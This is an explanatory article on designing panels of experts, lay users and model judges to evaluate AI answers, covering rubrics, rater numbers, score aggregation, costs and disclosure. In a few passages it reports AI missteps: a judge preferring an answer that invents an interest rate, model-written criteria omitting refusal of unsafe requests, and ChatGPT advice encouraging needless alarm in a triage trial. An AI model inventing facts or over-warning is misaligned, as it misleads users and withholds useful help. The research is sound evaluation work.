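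Experts and models can agree closely on a flawed standard. Buckley and colleagues used their trained judge to score GPT-5 when it had seen only about the first 40 words of a case. GPT-5 earned at least 80% of the marks on all four landmark cases. They suspect that the rubrics sometimes reward good guesses instead of clinical reasoning. If so, a judge that matched the physicians perfectly would also reward those guesses.

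### What happens when the model writes the criteria

In all these medical studies, people gave the judges instructions or criteria. Without them, even closely related models can disagree. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), two successive models from one family rated the importance of 171 test items for AI-written clinical notes, and their kappa was only 0.177. Two models from different families that graded with a written rubric had a much higher kappa of 0.662, though the two comparisons did not use identical sets of items.

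A company might save money by having the model write the rubric as well. *RubricBench* tested this on 1,147 pairs of answers to requests about general topics, science, coding and safety. People had already chosen the better answer in each pair. The benchmark selected for difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Before reading the answers, two people independently wrote criteria for each request as yes-or-no questions, and a senior reviewer merged their lists.

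The table shows how often four of the seven model judges picked the better answer.

| Judge | No written criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven judges were more accurate with human criteria than with the models' own, by 22 to 28 percentage points. Chen and colleagues' survey gives the average improvement as 27%, but the unit is percentage points. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, rose from 58.0% to 85.3%, which is 27 points, or a relative increase of 47%. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, where the better answer is easier to recognise.

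People also did badly with the models' criteria. On a sample of 100 pairs, two human judges were right 92% of the time with human criteria and 61% with criteria that Gemini had written, so the problem was mostly the criteria rather than who applied them. Poor criteria can be worse than none. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment on another set of answers in which simple model-written rubrics reduced GPT-4o's accuracy to 42.9%, from 55.6% without a rubric.

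The models' lists of criteria were often longer than the human lists, but they recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, depending on the method. More than half of the models' criteria matched nothing on the human list. The matching was strict, so a vaguer version of a human criterion counted as a miss.

The examples suggest that models tend to miss problems with the request itself. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human criteria required the answer to ask for the rate. The model's criteria checked the arithmetic, so its judge preferred an answer that made up a 3% rate. Another user wanted a program to translate every possible database query from one language into another, which is unrealistic. The human criteria required the answer to say so, while the model's criteria required particular programming tools. The models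 also tended to leave out the need to refuse an unsafe request. The 2024 models in the interviews mostly restated the question, which is a similar weakness.

Judges did not always follow the human criteria. In one case, a judge noted that an answer lacked the complete piece of code that the criteria required, but chose it anyway because its explanation was better.

*RubricBench* calls the nine people who wrote its criteria experts. They were practitioners familiar with the subjects and doctoral students in computer science or related fields, all with experience of evaluating language models. Some were presumably domain experts on the coding questions, but the benchmark has no section on medicine, diet or teaching. Its results are good evidence that careful people write better criteria than models do, but they don't show whether a dietitian would write better criteria than a client.

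*RubricRAG* compares a model's criteria with physicians'. In one case, about a woman in labour, a small model (Qwen3-14B) wrote ten sensible but general criteria about urgent transfer and warning signs. It left out the physicians' specific points, such as what to do if the umbilical cord comes out before the baby or if she bleeds heavily after the birth.

The model's list also had a basic scoring error. Five of the ten criteria describe something a good answer does, such as avoiding a definite diagnosis without an examination, but carry negative points. An answer that met all ten would gain 17 points, lose 17 and score zero. Mistakes like this may help explain why the physicians' own answers, which averaged 37% under the physicians' criteria, averaged slightly below zero under the model's.

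A larger model might well avoid the error. Even the small one improved when the researchers showed it physicians' criteria for 20 similar questions. The average score for the physicians' answers rose to 41%, and the correlation between scores based on the model's criteria and those based on the physicians' criteria rose from 0.43 to 0.55.

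## How to build an evaluation panel

A small model wrote better medical criteria after seeing physicians' criteria for similar questions, so a company that uses models to write criteria still needs people to write the first set. After describing the interviews, Szymanski and colleagues propose who should do each part of the work and when.

### A workflow in stages

| When | Who | Task | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
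| Before anyone sees an answer | Experts | Write detailed criteria from the question alone | The criteria reflect professional standards and not the features of a particular answer |
| Before anyone sees an answer | Models | Check that an answer covers what the question asks, and help people turn vague wishes into checkable statements | Models do routine work cheaply, but may copy faults from answers they are shown |
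| After reading answers, if the budget allows | Experts | Mark errors, gaps and faulty reasoning | Some faults are hard to foresee |
| During usability tests | Lay users | React to the answers, especially their clarity, layout and tone | Developers run these tests anyway, so the extra cost is low |

Szymanski and colleagues compare the first stage to the advice that teachers write a marking scheme before they read students' work. When the experts return, they should annotate the answers slowly instead of ranking them, because they are more likely to react to whatever the answers happen to look like if they rank them quickly. The researchers worry less about answers influencing lay users, whose job on the panel is to react to the product.

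They also advise against making every criterion checkable. Some participants left a criterion broad on purpose, to mark a point that people should discuss.

Chi and colleagues suggest a similar division of work for emotional support. Users rate how a reply feels, clinically informed criteria are used to identify what it does, and models apply those criteria to large numbers of replies.

The reasons in the table are plausible, but Szymanski and colleagues acknowledge that the workflow is untested. No one has shown that this order produces better evaluations than, for example, having everyone review the answers together.

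### What lay users know before they read

The most doubtful part of the workflow is that lay users join only when there are answers to react to. In the interviews, lay users named many criteria before they read any answers. The former mathematics students averaged 2.0 criteria about giving examples at that stage, against the teachers' 0.8. After reading, the former students added an average of only 0.2, probably because they had already covered the point. But people who join at the usability test haven't listed their criteria beforehand, and they may ask for examples only if the answers conspicuously lack them.

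Price is even easier to overlook. If none of the answers about the cinnamon cereal mentions what the alternatives cost, a tester comparing them sees no difference in price information and may not bring it up. The dietitians may not think of it either. Szymanski and colleagues cite research on experts' blind spots in teaching, which is a good reason to ask users earlier.

The clients should be people who are actually trying to control their blood sugar. If each took ten minutes, as in the interviews, ten of them could write criteria for the cereal question in less than two hours of paid time. The dietitians could read the clients' lists after finishing their own.

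### How many raters a criterion needs

Once the criteria exist, somebody has to apply them, and one rater is rarely enough. The Spearman-Brown formula, which two psychologists published separately in 1910, predicts how reliable an average becomes as raters are added. If r is the reliability of one rater and n is the number of raters:

reliability of the average = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Rearranging it gives the number of raters needed to reach a target reliability R:

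n = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R))

For a target of 0.8, this simplifies to 4 × (1 − r) / r. The next table applies it to the lay raters in the emotional-support study. The ranges come from the 95% confidence intervals that Chi and colleagues give for a single rater.

| Group of behaviours | One rater | Average of three | Raters needed for 0.8 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 0.29 | 0.55 | 10 | 6 to 23 |
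| Reframe | 0.27 | 0.53 | 11 | 7 to 30 |
| Endorse | 0.08 | 0.21 | 46 | 18 to no finite number |

The study's roughly three ratings per reply were therefore far too few for Endorse, but the figure of 46 raters is very uncertain. The interval for a single rater runs from −0.01 to 0.19, and if the true value is zero, adding raters won't help.

*PainterBench* (2026), a test of AI models' drawings, shows how to plan with such uncertain figures. It estimates reliability from a pilot with 30 drawings, then uses the lower end of the estimate to set the number of raters, up to a maximum of 25. Reaching its target reliability of 0.75 required 12 raters for creativity and 8 for recognisability, so it chose 12 for both. For Endorse, the same procedure would call for the maximum of 25 raters, and reliability would still be about 0.68, below the target, if the estimate of 0.08 is right. In that case,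 it makes more sense to rewrite the criterion or find other raters.

Most criteria need fewer raters. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to collecting ratings of words, suggests that 10 to 20 are usually enough. A large panel's average score can be reliable even when individual raters often disagree. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), trained raters scored language learners' speech. The scores of any two raters had an average correlation of only 0.40, but the average of all 80 raters' scores had a reliability of about 0.98.

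A fixed budget can pay for more raters per answer or more answers, and two studies favor different choices. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated comparisons between two models and found that rating fewer items up to 100 times each could make the results easier to reproduce. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) studied rankings of translation systems and found that one rating on every document gave more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many. These results may not conflict, because the second study compared only one rating with two.

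Raters' personal habits affect how many raters each item needs. If the same harsh rater scores every answer, adding more answers doesn't average out the harshness. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for these habits, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on one measure in one dataset.

How many people should rate each answer depends on the panel's purpose. A company needs several people to rate an answer when deciding whether that answer is fit to publish. If it is comparing two AI systems, it can often have fewer people rate each answer and cover more questions, unless a pilot shows that raters disagree a lot.

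### What more raters cannot fix

More raters make an average more reliable, but not necessarily more valid.

Suppose each rater's score differs from the correct score for two reasons. One is bias, an error that everyone in the group shares, and the other is random variation between raters. If the random errors are independent, the average of n raters has this expected squared error:

expected squared error = bias² + variance / n

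In an invented example, lay raters judge the accuracy of dietary advice with a bias of 0.5 points and a standard deviation of 1.0. Experts have a bias of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The variance is the standard deviation squared, which gives these errors:

| Raters | Lay raters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.250 | 0.650 |
| 3 | 0.583 | 0.223 |
| 10 | 0.350 | 0.074 |
| 100 | 0.260 | 0.016 |
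| Lower limit | 0.250 | 0.010 |

Three experts do better than any number of lay raters, because the lay error never falls below 0.25. But three lay raters do better than one expert, and 13 lay raters do better than two experts. A company that can afford only one dietitian might learn more from a group of clients, even about accuracy.

Now suppose the criterion is "I could follow this advice", and experts overestimate what people can follow by 0.5, while lay raters are off by only 0.1. The error for five lay raters is then 0.21. The error for experts never falls below 0.25, so five lay raters do better than any number of experts.

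With yes-or-no votes, a larger panel can even be less likely to catch a problem. If each lay rater has a 40% chance of noticing that a reply endorses someone's guess, a majority of a three-person panel will notice it about 35% of the time, but a majority of a 45-person panel will notice it less than 10% of the time. Most raters miss the endorsement, and a larger panel's vote is more likely to reflect that.

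Bias does less harm when a company only wants to rank answers. If clients score every answer half a point too high, the order stays the same, but it can change if they are more generous to some answers, such as long ones.

### Matching each criterion to the people who can judge it

Adding raters reduces noise but not the bias they share. A company should therefore assign each criterion to the cheapest group that shows little bias on it, then add raters from that group until their average rating is reliable enough.

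A rater's likely bias depends on what the criterion requires them to know. Any person or model can check a criterion that requires only the answer and a food label. Criteria that require clinical knowledge need an expert, and those that depend on the rater's own budget, tastes or understanding need a user.

Suppose an AI system tells the cereal shopper that the cinnamon cereal is a poor choice because a serving has 12 grams of added sugar. It suggests a bran cereal with 9 grams of added sugar, 5 grams of fibre and 4 grams of protein, and adds that skipping carbohydrates at dinner would also help. The first four criteria below come from the interviews, and the last three are illustrations.

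| Criterion | Written by | Best judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suggested cereal has under 20% of the daily value of added sugar, and at least 10% for fibre and protein | Dietitian | Anyone with the label, or a model | Fails: 18% for sugar and for fibre, but only 8% for protein |
| The answer avoids the term "glycemic index" | Dietitian | A text search | Passes |
| The answer gives every ingredient in the cinnamon cereal | Client | Anyone with the packet, or a model | Fails |
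| The answer compares the prices of the alternatives | Client | Anyone, or a model | Fails |
| The answer asks which medicines the person takes | Dietitian | Anyone, or a model | Fails |
| The advice is safe for this person | Dietitian | Dietitians | Doubtful: skipping carbohydrates could be dangerous for someone on insulin |
| I would eat this on a weekday morning | Client | People trying to control their blood sugar | Varies from person to person |

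Dietitians wrote four of the seven criteria but have to judge only one. This saves a lot of expert time, but they should still check a sample of the other results. For example, a dietitian would probably excuse the breakfast's failure on protein, because half a cup of milk would add about 4 grams and bring it above the minimum.

The table also assumes that people can apply the criteria easily, but the lay raters in the emotional-support study missed many endorsements despite having written definitions. A company should therefore have experts and the cheaper raters test each criterion on the same set of perhaps 30 answers. If the experts disagree with one another, the company has no firm standard for measuring bias, and the criterion probably needs rewriting.

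Model judges need the same test on each criterion. In *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), 15 clinicians and an early version of a model judge rated simulated conversations between a chatbot and people who might be at risk of suicide. The model's ratings matched the clinicians' 60% of the time on whether the chatbot was validating and collaborative, but only 41% of the time on how well the chatbot asked about suicide risk. Overall agreement alone would have hidden the model's weaker results on suicide risk, the more dangerous criterion to misjudge.

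*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a useful check on rubrics that clinicians wrote for a model judge. The rubrics were for scoring notes that an AI system had made from recorded medical appointments. For each case, a clinician first picked the best and worst of three to five notes. The model judge then scored both notes three times with the clinician's rubric, and the researchers accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest. About half the rubrics passed. A rubric that passes reproduces the clinician's opinion of two notes the clinician has already seen, but that opinion could still be wrong.

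### When the groups disagree

Even a well-chosen panel will sometimes produce conflicting scores. The simplest response is to average them, which can reward a dangerous answer for being pleasant. Suppose dietitians score three answers for safety and clients score them for usefulness, both out of 10:

| Answer | Dietitians: safety | Clients: usefulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 10 | 7.0 |
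| B | 9 | 3 | 6.0 |
| C | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |

A has the highest average score, although the dietitians consider it unsafe. The company could instead set a minimum safety score of 6 and let the clients rank whatever remains. This would remove A and put C ahead of B. The company also wouldn't have to decide how many points of usefulness make up for a point of danger, a trade-off that goes unnoticed when the scores are averaged.

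A middle course is to cap the score. In *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians score AI opinions on medical cases from 0 to 3 on each criterion. If a diagnosis, conclusion or treatment plan is based on an invented fact, the score on the corresponding criterion can't be higher than 1.

Whoever enforces a safety minimum has great power over which answers are rejected. Suppose each of three dietitians catches 70% of dangerous answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent. If one flag is enough to reject an answer, the panel catches 97% of the dangerous answers but rejects 14% of the safe ones. If rejection takes two flags, the panel catches 78% of the dangerous answers and rejects fewer than 1% of the safe ones.

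The number of flags required to reject an answer can matter a great deal. In Armbruster and colleagues' study of medical answers, a one-flag rule would have rejected 16 of GPT-4's 100 answers, and a two-flag rule would have rejected one. A sensible compromise is to hold back any answer with a single flag until more experts have looked at it.

A model judge may be unable to enforce a minimum standard. In the VERA-MH test, clinicians rated the chatbot's behaviour "Actively Damaging" 7% of the time, but the model judge never gave that rating. "Best Practice" made up 88% of its ratings, compared with 46% of the clinicians'.

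Experts can also set the minimum so that it rewards excessive caution, which ChatGPT's advice encouraged in the German triage trial. The safety criteria should therefore count needless alarm as a fault.

When experts disagree about the criteria, another expert can decide. *PanCanBench* (2026), a set of questions about pancreatic cancer, had two oncology fellows write rubrics for the same questions. An AI system merged the criteria that meant the same thing and left the rest in. A third fellow then decided which criteria to keep and how many points each was worth.

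Adding an expert to settle disagreements works well for gaps and duplicates but less well for differences of principle. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes before rating 360 AI responses, and the researchers attribute their remaining disagreement to different professional frameworks. A fourth psychiatrist could have produced a single score, but only by choosing one framework over the others. Reporting the scores separately would be more honest.

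Some conflicts between experts and users are also matters of principle. If a dietitian wants an answer to leave out popular diets and a client wants to compare them, the dietitian should prevail if a diet is dangerous for that client. If the dietitian only thinks the diets don't work very well, the client has a good claim to an answer that describes them and includes the dietitian's opinion.

### Two panels in practice

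*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* describes how a team with limited time tried to involve experts. A researcher spent 12 weeks in 2025 with three developers at an American university who were building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The experts were consultants from the university's teaching centre and others with teaching expertise.

The developers wrote the first criteria from guidance they found online, but considered them too generic. They then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts. The experts revised the criteria, compared the chatbot's answers with a model judge's scores, and tried the chatbot. Several found the task confusing because they had to judge the criteria while a model judged the chatbot. One wanted to receive the criteria in advance, and another wanted to change the wording during the session and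 see immediately how the scores changed.

The team next asked experts to rate the chatbot's answers. This soon proved too tedious, because the experts had to read a whole conversation, decide which criteria applied, and justify each rating. The developers took over the rating, reasoning that the workshops had taught them how an expert would judge. They also used a model judge, although its scores could change when they altered its instructions.

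The return of the experts was the part of the process that failed, and Szymanski and colleagues' workflow already treats it as optional. Other teams may well drop this stage first too. Marking only the faults in a few answers, as the workflow recommends, would probably have tired the experts less than scoring everything.

The developers also considered dropping criteria on which most answers scored perfectly, because those criteria did not help them compare models. Dropping them makes sense for a comparison but is risky for safety. Even if every answer avoids dangerous advice this month, the company needs to know if one gives it next month.

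The experts' concerns went beyond the quality of the scores to include repetitive work and the risk of being replaced. To supply training data, 18 experts typed more than 130 practice consultations with a simulated lecturer. One expert could do only two or three at a time before the problems became repetitive. The same expert felt uneasy about giving the "tips and tricks" of the job to a system that might replace it. The paper recommends that consent forms state whether a company will use experts' work for evaluation, training or a commercial product.

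*Xpertbench* (2026) is an example from a much larger organisation, the Chinese technology company ByteDance. Its 1,346 tasks come from professionals in fields including law, medicine and education. The professionals had to pass an examination and a trial task, and each could submit at most three tasks. A model drafted a rubric from each task and the professional's own answer. An expert then revised the draft and gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 10. At least one other expert reviewed every rubric, and senior experts rechecked about 30% of the tasks.

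Starting with a model's draft saves time, but it departs from the advice to have experts write criteria independently. Models tend to leave criteria out, and an expert correcting a draft may not notice what is missing. The benchmark doesn't compare its rubrics with rubrics experts wrote from scratch.

Experts first judged one GPT-5 answer to each task and explained their verdicts. The model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was given this example and the rubric to score the answers. It agreed with experts 52 percentage points more often than it disagreed, which means 76% agreement and 24% disagreement if every comparison counted as one or the other.

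The experts' work was so laborious that ByteDance used only 245 tasks for its main results. On these, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.2%, GPT-5.4 scored 64.8% and ByteDance's own Doubao 2.0 Pro scored 64.5%. Because the judge often disagrees with experts, such small gaps are weak evidence about which model is best. Education accounts for 329 of the 1,346 tasks, but the paper describes no role for students in judging the answers.

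### What a panel costs

Shah and colleagues give the most detailed account of costs. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours producing 3,108 acceptable rubrics. At $100 an hour, each rubric cost about $29.50, while a model wrote rubrics for 2 cents each. The researchers used only 1,646 of the clinicians' rubrics, so each one used cost about $56. But they scored 70 notes with each rubric, ten from each of seven versions of the software, so the clinicians' cost was about 80 cents per note.

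They recommend using rubrics from both clinicians and models, with a model doing the scoring. Having clinicians apply a model's rubric would be the worst combination, since it spends their expensive time on scoring, the easier job. With later versions of the software, a model's rubrics and a clinician's ranked notes about as similarly (median rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.46) as two clinicians' rubrics did (0.38 to 0.43). This was partly because the two clinicians' rubrics agreed less than they had with earlier versions (0.47 to 0.57), when the notes varied more in quality and were easier to rank. Canvas Medical, which makes the software, paid for the clinicians' work.

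Other tasks take far longer than the 18 minutes these clinicians needed. In *ProfBench* (2025), professionals spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, which included writing the question, producing 15 to 60 criteria and judging the answers. *Eye of Judgement* (Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues, 2025) divided 66 criteria for Russian-language answers into groups and assigned them to ten expert panels and a crowd panel. It collected two, three or five ratings, depending on the group. The project took 24,447 hours and cost $262,316, or less than $11 an hour.

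Simple labels and automatic scoring are much cheaper. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), it cost 41 pence to have three crowd workers label the opinions in a short text. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a model judge scored long research reports for an average of 27 cents each.

These figures give a rough budget for the cereal panel. *Qistas* (2026), a plan for testing the fairness of AI systems, assumes that a person can make 25 judgments an hour. At that rate, three dietitians would need 12 hours in total to each judge the safety of 100 answers, which would cost $1,200 at $100 an hour. Ten clients would need 40 hours in total to each judge whether they would follow the same answers, which would cost $600 at $15 an hour. If a criterion needed 46 lay raters, however, they would take 184 hours and cost $2,760. Three experts would then be cheaper, and probably less biased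 on anything that requires training.

Published costs for patients or students on a panel are hard to find. The closest example is *LexPilot* (2026), a Chinese test of legal advice, which paid 16 undergraduates $7 an hour to write requests for advice. Half of them had no legal training. Two legal experts, paid $15 an hour, then decided whether each request contained enough information. The students without legal training contributed incomplete questions that a lawyer might not think to write, but they did not judge the answers.

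Users can also do the judging. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), a plan for testing translation into two Namibian languages, would have five to ten volunteer native speakers rate each item instead of one or two raters with academic credentials. Native speakers are well placed to judge whether a sentence sounds natural. By contrast, *PatientAgentBench* (2026), which tests AI agents that deal with patients, uses 102 criteria that clinicians reviewed and several models apply.

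### What to disclose about the panel

A score means little to outsiders unless they know who gave it and under what conditions. "Experts rated the answers" could refer to friends of the developers or to a carefully chosen panel. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots' conversations with adolescents about mental health, describes its 12 clinicians well. The researchers chose seven from more than 100 applicants after interviews and a paid trial, and had worked with the other five before. The paper also reports the clinicians' experience, which ranged from 2 to 26 years, and the settings they worked in.

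A report should describe lay raters just as carefully, including whether they have the problem the AI answers address. The Namibian plan includes publishing volunteers' dialect, region, age band and profession, and whether they regularly use the translation service. For a cereal panel, the most important fact would be how many raters were trying to control their blood sugar.

The report should also include:

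- the full criteria and weights, with a note of who wrote each one and whether they had already seen answers, and from which model
- who applied each criterion, what they knew about the source of the answers, and the version and instructions of any model judge
- the number of ratings per answer, and the rules for excluding raters
- agreement on each criterion, separately for experts, lay users and models, with confidence intervals
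- the separate scores of experts and users, and the rule that combined them
- what the raters earned, who paid them, and whether the company was ranking its own product

The number of ratings per answer can be uneven. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) reports 488 ratings of 375 chatbot replies, but 270 of the replies had only one rating. It also gives the rules, set in advance, for excluding raters who gave almost the same score every time or saw too narrow a range of replies. Without such rules, a company could exclude raters whose scores it disliked.

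Shah and colleagues recommend publishing the spread of the scores alongside the agreement figures, so that readers don't blame the panel for low agreement caused by answers that were too similar.
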